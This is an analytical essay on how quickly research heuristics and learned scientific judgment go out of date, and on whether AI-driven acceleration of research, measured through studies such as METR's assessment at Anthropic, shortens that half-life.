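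A quicker method assumes that rules fail at a constant rate. The ten rules held for a combined 58 years, and five failed, which gives a half-life of ln 2 × 58/5, or 8 years. This is close to the estimate from the curve, but this method wouldn't show if half the rules had failed in the same year.

To find out whether automation has shortened the half-life, the group should compare failure rates between periods, not between old and new rules, since new rules have had less time to fail. The failure rate for each period is the number of failures divided by the total years that rules spent in use during that period. The comparison is fair only if the group checked its rules equally often in both periods.

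### A rule for dividing computing power

Machine learning has a well-documented heuristic that would be hard to enter in such a table. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020 by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, advised spending most of any increase in computing budget on a larger model rather than on more training text. For a tenfold increase, it recommended making the model about five and a half times as large and using less than twice as much text.

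In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, revised the rule. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the computing power would mean about three times as much of each. To test this, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), or 20 per parameter. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same computing power on much less text.

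The 2020 rule would therefore go into the table as lasting 26 months, even though it was wrong from the start and not made outdated by changes in the field. A laboratory that followed the 2022 advice in 2020 would have built better models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and traced its error to how the original team had counted computation and set up its training runs.

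The 2022 rule is still a reasonable guide to the best model for a fixed training budget, but developers now often consider the cost of running the model too. A small model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training one on far more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The rule has failed if the table lists it as "use about 20 tokens per parameter", but not if the table lists it as "use about 20 if only the cost of training matters".

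The expiry argument applies differently to these two cases. For rules that progress makes obsolete, as heavy use of language models did to the unqualified version of the 2022 rule, the new half-life is *H* divided by *k*. A mistaken rule like the one from 2020 lasts until someone runs the right comparison. If automation makes such comparisons easy to run, researchers will drop some heuristics from the list sooner, and the group's judgment will improve.

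## Testing learned judgment on later research

Researchers can't put much of their taste into words, so a survival curve, which requires a written list of heuristics, leaves much of it out. A time-split test avoids this problem by training a predictor on outcomes up to a certain date and testing it on later ones. Any loss of accuracy suggests that some of what the predictor learned has gone out of date. In the tests so far, language models trained to predict which papers will succeed have kept most of what they learned for at least a year and lost perhaps a third of it over five years. Both estimates are rough because it is hard to make later tests comparable with earlier ones.

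### How a time-split test works

Suppose the student's group keeps records of its email-sorting experiments and trains a model to predict which of two proposed experiments gave the better result. The model gets 80% right on new pairs from 2015 to 2020, the years it learned from, but only 65% on pairs from 2023. Guessing would get 50%, so the model's advantage over chance has halved, from 30 points to 15. The time this took is not quite the half-life of a heuristic, because the failure of one rule that applies everywhere can reduce accuracy more than the failure of ten that rarely apply.

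The fall from 80% to 65% might have nothing to do with expiry. A steady score might also hide expiry, mainly because of leakage. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone trains them on research outcomes. If that text includes papers from 2023, or discussions of which ones mattered, the model has already learned something about the test period, and its judgment will seem to last longer than it does. Companies often don't reveal the cutoff date of their training text, but a model cannot have been trained on anything that appeared after its release.

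A test on recent papers also mostly measures whether a model can predict quick attention, because those papers have had little time to collect citations. Judged by its early citations, LSTM would have looked unimportant in 1998.

Finally, the later questions may be harder or easier than the earlier ones. Telling a famous paper from an ignored one is easier than choosing between two moderately successful ones. If the papers in the later pairs are closer in success, accuracy will fall even if the model's judgment has not worsened.

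A better design is to train one copy of a model on old outcomes and another on new ones, then test both on the same recent questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. If the two training sets are equally large and reliable, the gap between the copies' scores shows how much value the older outcomes have lost as training data.

### Predicting which papers others will cite

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models, which they call Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers would get more citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024, matching the papers in each pair by subfield and approximate date. During training, the model reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons in writing, and gets a reward if it picks the more cited one. Training still improved accuracy when both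 papers in a pair came from the same professor, so the models learned more than whose work gets cited.

They then tested the models on 1,000 unseen pairs from the training period and on 904 pairs from 2025. A model scores a point only if it picks the right paper twice, once with the papers in each order. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. The table gives both sets of scores, in per cent, before and after training on citations. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

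| Model | Released | Training period, before | Training period, after | 2025 papers, before | 2025 papers, after | Change in trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | July 2025 | 69.7 | 82.7 | 71.7 | 83.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | 58.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 80.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 63.5 | 81.5 | 59.3 | 73.9 | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 58.2 | 79.9 | 56.1 | 72.5 | −7.4 |
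| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 50.2 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 68.8 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | September 2024 | 28.0 | 72.8 | 25.1 | 65.9 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | September 2024 | 5.3 | 61.9 | 23.3 | 66.3 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 58.7 | +0.8 |

Tong and colleagues emphasise that training helped every model on the 2025 papers, and conclude that the models learned stable signals of what researchers value. But after training, the scores of the four larger Qwen2.5 models fell by seven or eight points, while those of the Qwen3 models held steady or rose. All of them learned from the same citation data, so the age of that data can't explain the difference. It might be explained by the Qwen3 models being almost a year newer.

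The scores before training allow a rough check, though the result is an inference from the two sets of scores and not a finding that Tong and colleagues report. After training, Qwen3-30B led Qwen2.5-32B by 1.2 points on papers from the training period and by 9.2 points on 2025 papers, a difference of 8 points. Before training, it already led by 6.2 points on the older papers and 12.4 on the newer ones, a difference of 6.2 points. About three quarters of the 8-point difference was therefore present before either model was trained on citation pairs.

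The newer models might have read some of the 2025 papers. To check, Tong and colleagues looked separately at papers from September to December 2025, after both Qwen3 models had come out. The trained Qwen3-30B scored 81.4% on these, compared with 83.4% on papers from January to July, and Qwen3-4B scored 80.4% compared with 80.9%. The later group had only 194 pairs, so drops this small could easily be due to chance. The Qwen3 models therefore didn't need to have seen a paper to judge it well. They may have done better because they knew what the field was working on in early 2025. That would fit the expiry argument, since a model with more recent background knowledge would lose less. Or Qwen3 may be better for reasons unrelated to its age. Llama 3.1, the oldest of the eight, did not get worse, though its scores were low on both tests.

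The improvement from citation training is more relevant to learned judgment than the total score. For Qwen3-30B, training added 13.0 points on papers from the training period and 11.4 on 2025 papers. For Qwen2.5-32B, it added 18.0 and 14.6. For seven of the eight models, the improvement was between a tenth and a quarter smaller on 2025 papers. If the two tests were equally hard, this reduction would be a fair estimate of how much learned judgment did not carry over into the following year.

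The tests were probably not equally hard. In computer science and physics, both tests used only pairs in which one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other. Tong and colleagues counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when those papers had been out for only seven to nineteen months. A paper that gets 32 citations ahead so quickly is an obvious success, so the 2025 pairs may have been easier, and the results may understate how far the judgment had gone out of date. In mathematics, too few pairs had so wide a gap, so the minimum for 2025 was only 12, which probably made those pairs harder.

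The Qwen2.5 results are weak evidence that judgment expires faster in computer science, the faster-moving field, than in physics. After citation training, the four larger models scored 7 to 12 points lower on 2025 pairs than on earlier ones in computer science, and 2 to 3 points lower in physics. But before any citation training, three of the four had scored 5 or 6 points higher on the 2025 physics pairs than on earlier ones, which suggests that the 2025 pairs were easier. The smaller drop in physics may partly reflect this, since training helped less on 2025 papers in both fields.

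Tong and colleagues also used Scientific Judge to train a second system to propose follow-up ideas to a given paper. It learned from papers published between January and July 2025. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons for papers from the same months, and in 83.0% for papers from August to December. But three other language models chose the better idea in each comparison, and their choices were not checked against experiments or later citations. If their judgment was as out of date as the system's, the comparison would not show it.

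### Predicting where a study will be published

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, came closer to the better design. They sorted the journals in each field into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and trained models to predict which tier had accepted a study. The models saw a short description of the study's question and theory, without its methods, results, authors or journal. The journal's decision is already final when a paper comes out. Gong and colleagues object to citations because they take time to accumulate, and because a famous journal or author can attract them regardless of the idea.

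A test in management research used two copies of Qwen3-30B, one trained on recent records and the other on records from 2015 to 2020. Both judged the same 120 studies, all published after June 2025.

| Who judged the management studies | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained on recent records | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on 2015–2020 records | 46.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
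| Average of 11 leading AI models without this training | 31.1% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

The copy with older training lost about a third of its skill above chance, dropping from 33 points to 22. It still did better than the editors, although their figure leaves out 31 studies on which their vote was tied. The older copy also predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues think this is because journals now receive more submissions and accept a smaller share, so work that would have reached a top journal in 2017 no longer does. They conclude that the signal of quality lasts but the standard shifts, so models will need periodic retraining.

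The figures are consistent with this explanation. Thirty of the 120 studies were in the top tier, so predicting "exceptional" 50% too often means about 15 surplus predictions, all wrong. The older copy got 14 fewer studies right than the newer one, so the higher bar could account for most of the loss, although the newer copy probably also got some of those 15 wrong. If so, anyone using the older model could correct much of the error by making it rate fewer studies exceptional, without teaching it anything new about what makes a good study. Having both copies rank pairs of studies would test this directly, since a change in the bar would not affect the rankings.

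If five years of extra age caused the whole loss, and skill fell at a constant rate, skill would halve in about eight years, but this estimate is very uncertain. With only 120 studies, the true gap between the two copies could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 24 points, so the halving time could range from about three years to never. The older records also contained a quarter fewer examples (3,368 against 4,479), so the copy trained on them might have done somewhat worse even if nothing had changed.

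The experiment could understate how quickly judgment goes out of date. Both copies started from a model released in July 2025, so the copy trained on older records still had recent general knowledge of the field, and only its knowledge of journal decisions was out of date. A researcher who had stopped reading in 2020 would lack both kinds of recent knowledge and might do much worse. The untrained model scored no better than chance, so recent general knowledge was not enough by itself, but it may have helped the copy trained on older records apply what it had learned. To test fully outdated judgment, Gong and colleagues would have needed a base model trained only on text from 2020 or earlier.

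The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Gong and colleagues compared old and new records only in management, so nobody knows whether judgment lasts longest in the fields that are easiest to learn.

### Noise in researchers' own ratings

Many research groups use expert ratings instead of citations or journal decisions to train and test AI systems that propose ideas, but experts don't always rate the same idea the same way twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven ideas on each of two occasions, usually a few weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was adapted from a published paper in the researcher's area and was the same both times, but the researchers weren't told this. They rated each idea on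 eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score out of ten, which produced 7,938 ratings.

Researchers often scored the repeated idea differently the second time. The test-retest reliability of the overall score was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice, so one person's score has to change by about 4.4 points out of ten before we can be confident the change isn't just random variation.

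Between the two sessions, Zhang and colleagues fitted the AI system's method of choosing ideas to the first set of ratings. In the second session, the system's ideas scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the score of the repeated idea, which was unchanged, rose by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain of 0.29 became a loss of 0.16, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that researchers' standards had drifted, and that fitting an AI to a single set of ratings produces gains that don't last.

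Their title claims more than the results support. Noise moves each person's score up or down at random, while drift moves scores in a shared direction. Low reliability is evidence of noise. The only possible evidence of drift is the average shift of 0.44 points, and chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation under eight rules for handling outliers, and the shift was statistically significant under only one. If people's judgment was gradually changing, the shift should also have been larger for those who waited longer between sessions, but it was not. In a separate group of 24 people who rated all seven ideas twice, the average rise was only 0.13 points, which was not significant either.

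The disappearance of the gain after the correction is therefore inconclusive. If the 0.44 points were mostly noise, subtracting them made the estimate less accurate. The margin of error after the correction runs from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. The system also had little room to improve, because on average nearly three of the six AI ideas were the same in both sessions.

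The relative importance that researchers gave to the eight criteria did not change detectably, as expected with a median gap of only 23 days. A study this short could not have detected heuristics expiring with a half-life of four years, at which about 1% fail in 23 days, or even six months, at which about 8% do.

Noise in the ratings still affects time-split tests. If experts change their minds at random, no model can match their ratings perfectly, and accuracy on a small test set can seem to fall from one year to the next when nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some ideas in every round of ratings so that researchers can measure the noise and subtract it from any apparent drift. Repeating several ideas per person would work better than repeating only one, as they did.

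### Proposals written from last year's literature

Choosing between two finished papers is easier than coming up with a project. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems propose the kind of research that people go on to do. It lets the model choose the problem, whereas TasteVal gives every participant the same one. Six language models searched the literature published through the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and computing, and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared these proposals with 11,566 papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

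They scored the proposals on how closely their references matched those of the 2026 papers, and on how often the proposals and papers shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan. For a human benchmark, they measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The models reached about 26% of the human level on references and 18% on ideas.

Models working from the literature of 2025 mostly failed to anticipate the research of 2026, but outdated judgment may not be the reason. If it were, models with older training data should have done worse, yet they did better on ideas. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data ended in August 2024 and February 2025, averaged 26% of the human level on ideas, while four models released in 2026 averaged 14%. The newer models were slightly ahead on references, with 28% compared with 22%.

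A comparison within a single model supports the same conclusion. The training data of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ended in March 2026, so it could have included some of the papers from the first three months of the year but none of the later ones. Relative to the human level, the model's ideas matched the papers from before and after that date about equally well. If its judgment had gone out of date quickly, or if it had been repeating papers from its training data, it should have done worse on the later ones.

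A model with outdated taste should also propose ideas that resemble older research. Zhong and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals in one area, automated research. The proposals overlapped less with earlier literature (4% to 6%) than the human papers from 2026 did (10%). The human papers also repeated earlier approaches and research plans many times more often. About 3.4% of them used an approach that closely matched an earlier one, compared with at most about 0.5% of the proposals. The model's approaches were unlike those in either the 2025 or the 2026 papers, so it was not just repeating the research of 2025.

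The models were better at finding topics than at deciding what to do about them. In the same area, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was assigned a topic and could read other proposals, it covered about 95% of the tasks that human researchers worked on, weighted by how common each task was, and 91% of their methods, but only half of the combinations of task and method. Outdated taste would more likely show up as a preference for problems the field had moved past than as a gap in these combinations.

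Part of the gap comes from the human benchmark. Researchers writing in 2026 could read one another's work during the year, while the models' library contained nothing after December. Some of the 2026 papers also continue earlier projects by the same group, so they have more in common with the published record than an outsider's proposal would.

Zhong and colleagues treat the 2026 papers as a record of what researchers chose to do, good or bad, so a proposal that matches them isn't necessarily right. To find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they had eleven reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 50 for expected success and the papers 71. The unmatched proposals scored 47. The models therefore seem to be weak at turning a problem into a workable plan. That weakness would limit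 them even in a field that never changed, so most of the gap is not evidence that their judgment has gone out of date.

A variant of IdeaTaste could directly measure how quickly literature loses its value as a guide to new research. The same model would write proposals from literature ending in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and researchers would compare all of them with the same 2026 papers. A faster drop in matches as the literature got older would mean that it went out of date more quickly. The model's training data would have to end by 2023, because otherwise it would include much of the research missing from the older literature.

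## Estimating how much automation has sped a field up

Most half-lives in the previous two sections come from years when people did nearly all the research. To predict how long similar judgment would last in an automated field, a research group needs an estimate of *k*, the field's speed-up relative to its pace before automation. Measurements of AI research in 2026 ranged from about 1 to 3, while the best-known forecasts for biology and for technology as a whole imply about 10. Many other published figures measure faster coding, more papers or more experiments, which don't necessarily make a heuristic go out of date.

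### Why faster work is not the same as faster progress

Companies publish figures about code because it is easy to count. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and developers working with AI agents finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. But coding is only part of research. If it takes half of a team's time, even instant coding would only double the team's pace. Coding six times as fast would cut a 100-day project to 50 + 50/6, or about 58 days, making the team 1.7 times as fast.

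For this reason, Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR argues that a large rise in Anthropic's code output does not necessarily mean an equal rise in research speed, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Researchers can exceed this ceiling by changing how they work. For example, they might spend an afternoon testing an idea that they would once have debated for a week.

The same arithmetic applies to any single step. The essay *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* describes Biomni, a Stanford system that ran a genome-wide search for disease-linked variants in 20 minutes, a job that typically takes months. If that search took three months of a ten-year drug project, eliminating it would speed up the project by less than 3%.

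More papers do not necessarily mean faster progress. The essay summarises work by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, who found that scientists who adopt AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by 4.63%. Some of the difference in output may be because productive scientists adopt AI sooner.

Counting experiments comes closer to measuring progress, but a laboratory can run ten times as many and learn little if most of them vary the same few settings. Attempts can also fail. In March 2026, when Google DeepMind analysed 200 of its Aletheia system's candidate solutions to mathematical problems, only 6.5% correctly solved the problem as intended. Counting candidates would have overstated the number of useful results fifteenfold.

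Heuristics go out of date when progress changes what works. The student's rule about trying a larger dataset first failed because ready-made language models became available. The rule would still work if the methods had stayed the same, however many more papers and experiments the field had produced.

### Forecasts of a tenfold speed-up

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. This gives a *k* of 10 for 50 years in 5 or 100 years in 10, but 5 for 50 years in 10 and 20 for 100 years in 5. The forecast assumes AI systems that can do the work of Nobel laureates in many fields at once. In February 2026 Amodei was 90% confident that such systems would exist within ten years.

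Amodei accepts that the speed of physical processes, scarce data and regulation will limit what intelligence can achieve. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* raises a separate doubt that AI mostly speeds up work within established frameworks and might use up the easy results, then slow down. The research organisation Forethought has described the same speed-up for technology in general, a century of progress in a decade. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, mentions such a decade among the outcomes people expect if AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly.

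These forecasts are for an average over a decade, so they are compatible with *k* being much lower in the first year or two and much higher later. Near-term forecasts have sometimes been too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Google's two accounts of its own progress

AI's involvement in coding can rise sharply without significantly speeding up research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement at the company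 rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He used the term to cover AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Kavukcuoglu has also said that AI agents control part of the laboratory's computing budget and run their own experiments for the next Gemini model, but that full recursive self-improvement is still far away (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*).

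Both accounts could be true even without the difference in definition. If improvements get harder to find each year, AI might contribute a lot just to keep progress at its old rate. *k* would then be well above 1 relative to how fast the laboratory would now move without AI, but still 1 relative to its past pace. The comparison with the past is the right one for the expiry of heuristics, because a rule that progress makes obsolete fails at the same point whether people or machines caused the progress.

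### An outside measurement at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the margin of error as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably already helping a little during that earlier period, so the speed-up over fully human research may be somewhat larger.

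METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old rate without it, and AI alone would account for a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The twofold figure is still the right one for estimating how quickly research judgment goes out of date.

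The estimate depends heavily on how analysts treat the benchmarks. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 figure may be a better guide to the judgment of AI researchers in general, since most of them have never used Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the internal models, which outsiders cannot test.

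Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The rest mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap by testing public models, because the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey and noted that respondents to similar surveys had been poorly calibrated.

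Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, if automation is a plausible cause. The company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. Neither view implies full automation, and the early evidence Owen presents in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* suggests that AI cannot yet achieve it.

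The evidence from Google and Anthropic need not conflict, since the two companies may be moving at different speeds. But they also measured progress differently, and the estimate of *k* depends on the scale used. Epoch AI's essay estimates software progress at about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50, meaning that training a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power as it did the year before. If progress rose to a hundredfold a year, the yearly gain in efficiency would be ten times as large, but developers would be making two tenfold steps a year instead of one, so *k* would be 2. Researchers usually count in such steps because they expect capability to rise by a similar amount each time computing power is multiplied by the same factor, and the estimate of *k* is wrong if it doesn't.

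### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI Builds AI* that better data might not settle how fast AI research is accelerating. They describe a July 2025 workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. New evidence might not resolve this disagreement because the groups held different assumptions about how AI research works.

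Research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running, while research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results. Someone who thinks engineering holds research back would see Google's fast migration as an early sign of a high *k*. Someone who thinks progress depends on choosing the right hypothesis would expect the migration to make little difference, and could explain METR's twofold estimate as a temporary gain from removing engineering delays.

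Workshop participants also heard evidence for both views. One successful researcher said that AI could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours, but Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. They recommend that companies share more indicators of automation, since outsiders depend on what the companies choose to release. For now, a group estimating how soon its judgment will go out of date should try several values of *k*.

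### From a speed-up to a half-life

Dividing the old half-life by *k* assumes that progress causes every failure. To allow for other causes, let one unit of progress be what the field achieved in a year at its old pace. Progress makes heuristics fail at a rate λp per unit, and hardware prices, funding and regulation make them fail at a rate λc per calendar year. A field that moves *k* times as fast completes *k* units a year, so the total failure rate is λc + *k*λp, and the half-life is

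ln 2 / (λc + *k*λp)

Suppose the half-life was five years before automation. The two rates then add up to ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 a year. If all failures come from progress, a *k* of 10 raises the total to 1.39 and cuts the half-life to 0.5 years. If half come from progress, each rate starts at 0.069. The same *k* then raises the total to 0.069 + 0.69, or 0.76, and cuts the half-life to 0.91 years.

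The table gives the new half-life, in years, for several values of *k*.

| *k* | Source of the value | All failures from progress | Half from progress | A fifth from progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Google, October 2026 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 | METR, with other companies' models | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | METR, main estimate | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | METR, top of the range | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
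| 10 | Amodei's forecast for biology | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.8 |

At the speeds that METR and Google measured, research judgment that normally lasts five years would still last more than a year and a half. It would drop to months only at the speeds that have been forecast.

A group that has kept a dated list of its heuristics can estimate the two rates by comparing periods. Suppose its rules failed at 14% a year before automation and 21% a year afterwards, while the field's pace doubled. The extra seven points come from one extra unit of progress a year, so λp is 0.07, and λc is the remaining 0.07. At a *k* of 10, the half-life would be 0.9 years. But if the pace had tripled, λp would be 0.035, and the half-life at a *k* of 10 would be 1.5 years.

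If the pace had risen by only 30%, λp would have to be 0.23, more than the entire failure rate before automation. Progress at a constant λp could not then explain the increase, and the group should look for another cause, such as more frequent checks of its rules.

The formula also assumes that rules fail at a steady rate, but the pandemic guidelines did not fail steadily. When a change in conditions makes many rules fail at once, the formula gives at best a long-run average.

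### Progress that leaves the heuristics standing

Even a correct *k* will overstate how quickly judgment goes out of date if the field moves faster in the same direction. Epoch AI's essay gives an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares LSTMs with transformers, the design behind today's language models. With a training budget of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times that budget, it was 26 times as efficient, so the advantage roughly quadrupled without any new invention.

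The study's total gain, extrapolated to a training budget of 10²³ operations, exceeded 20,000-fold. Most of it came from the move to transformers and the 2022 rule for balancing model size against training text. Researchers who had learned what worked for LSTMs had to relearn much of it when the field switched to transformers. But once transformers were standard, companies could get large further gains from bigger training runs while many of the rules for building transformers still held. Someone who used efficiency gains alone to estimate how quickly knowledge goes out of date would have expected far more of those rules to fail.

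The extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the overall progress in software to better data. Better data could well make heuristics obsolete, as when the student's group gained more from removing wrong labels than from collecting more emails. The share of progress that leaves old heuristics intact is therefore unknown, but probably not small. If AI draws scientists towards data-rich topics, as Hao and colleagues found, that share may grow.

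If *k* is 4, judgment might therefore go out of date up to four times as fast. The main exception is rules about work that AI takes over, which can go out of date even faster, such as the rule against projects that take a fortnight to code.

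## Comparing the supply of feedback with the rate of drift

Dividing an old half-life by *k* gives the time a research group has before it must relearn its judgment. Whether it can relearn in that time depends on how many outcomes it sees, so the useful measure is how much the field changes between outcomes. If outcomes speed up as much as the field does, the group loses no accuracy. If the field speeds up tenfold and outcomes arrive no faster, results from learning theory suggest that the group's error roughly doubles, even though the half-life is ten times shorter.

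### Drift per outcome

Suppose the student's group finishes 20 projects a year, and the field changes slowly enough that no rule for choosing projects gains or loses more than 2 percentage points of accuracy in a year. A rule's accuracy then changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001, between one outcome and the next. This drift per outcome, Δ, equals the drift per year divided by the feedback rate, so the group could halve it by finishing 40 projects a year, or by also learning the outcomes of 20 of a neighbouring group's projects each year.

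Patents offer some evidence that knowledge goes out of date as new ideas appear, not simply as years pass. In *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, Caballero and Jaffe (1993) took a random 1% sample of US patents granted from 1975 to 1992 and traced more than 80,000 citations to patents as old as 1900. They compared the assumption that old ideas lose their usefulness at a steady yearly rate with the assumption that the loss depends on how many newer ideas have appeared. The second assumption left about 30% less of the variation unexplained. They estimated that knowledge lost about 3% of its usefulness a year at the start of the 20th century and 10% to 12% a year in 1990, which would shorten its half-life from 23 years to about 6.

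Their model assumes a constant loss per new idea, so it isn't evidence that drift per outcome stays the same when a field speeds up. Patent citations, like papers' reference lists, show which ideas inventors used, not whether their judgment was sound. But if the model is roughly right, an inventor who kept up with every new idea would have found each one about as disruptive in 1990 as in 1900. An inventor who could read only a fixed number of patents a year would have seen the field change three or four times as much from one patent to the next in 1990 as in 1900.

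### How much of the past to learn from

Old outcomes help a group average out luck, but they come from a field that has since changed. Learning theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, trace the work to Helmbold and Long, who let the right answers drift while the mix of questions stayed fixed, and to Bartlett, who let both drift.

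Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the trade-off in a simple form. If a learner uses only the *n* most recent outcomes, then apart from constant factors

error ≈ √(*d*/*n*) + *n*Δ

Here, error means how much less accurate the learner is than the best rule available to it. The first term comes from luck and shrinks as the learner uses more outcomes. The second comes from drift and grows as the learner uses older outcomes. The number *d* is the VC dimension of the learner's rules, a measure of how flexible they are. It is the largest number of cases that the rules could sort into good and bad in every possible way. A single cut-off, such as "accept any project that takes less than *x* days", has a *d* of 1. A score that weighs nine features of a project has a *d* of 10, so it takes more outcomes to learn.

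The best *n* is where one more outcome reduces the first term by exactly as much as it adds to the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives √*d*/(2*n*^(3/2)) = Δ, and therefore

*n* ≈ 0.63 *d*^(1/3) / Δ^(2/3)

error ≈ 1.89 (*d*Δ)^(1/3)

The constants 0.63 and 1.89 depend on how the two terms are scaled, but the powers do not. Long proved that a learner can achieve an error proportional to (*d*Δ)^(1/3), and Barve and Long proved that no learner can do better in the worst case. Real drift may be easier to track than the worst case. For example, if a field returns to an earlier state, some of its old outcomes become useful again.

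A group can't use the formula directly because it doesn't know Δ, but Mazzetto and Upfal's method works without estimating the drift. It starts with the latest outcome, then uses the latest 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each step it compares how the rules perform on the shorter and longer records. It continues until the results differ by more than luck would explain, which means the field has probably changed, and then it stops at the shorter record. The method does almost as well as one given the drift in advance. But the guarantee is of little use to a small group, because the proof multiplies the luck term by 21. Even with every other constant set to 1, the guaranteed limit on error stays above 100% until the group has more than 441 outcomes.

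### A tenfold speed-up, with and without more outcomes

For AI research, a *k* of 10 is still a forecast. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 20% chance that AI systems improving AI software will compress more than ten years of progress into less than one year, and about a 60% chance that they will compress more than three.

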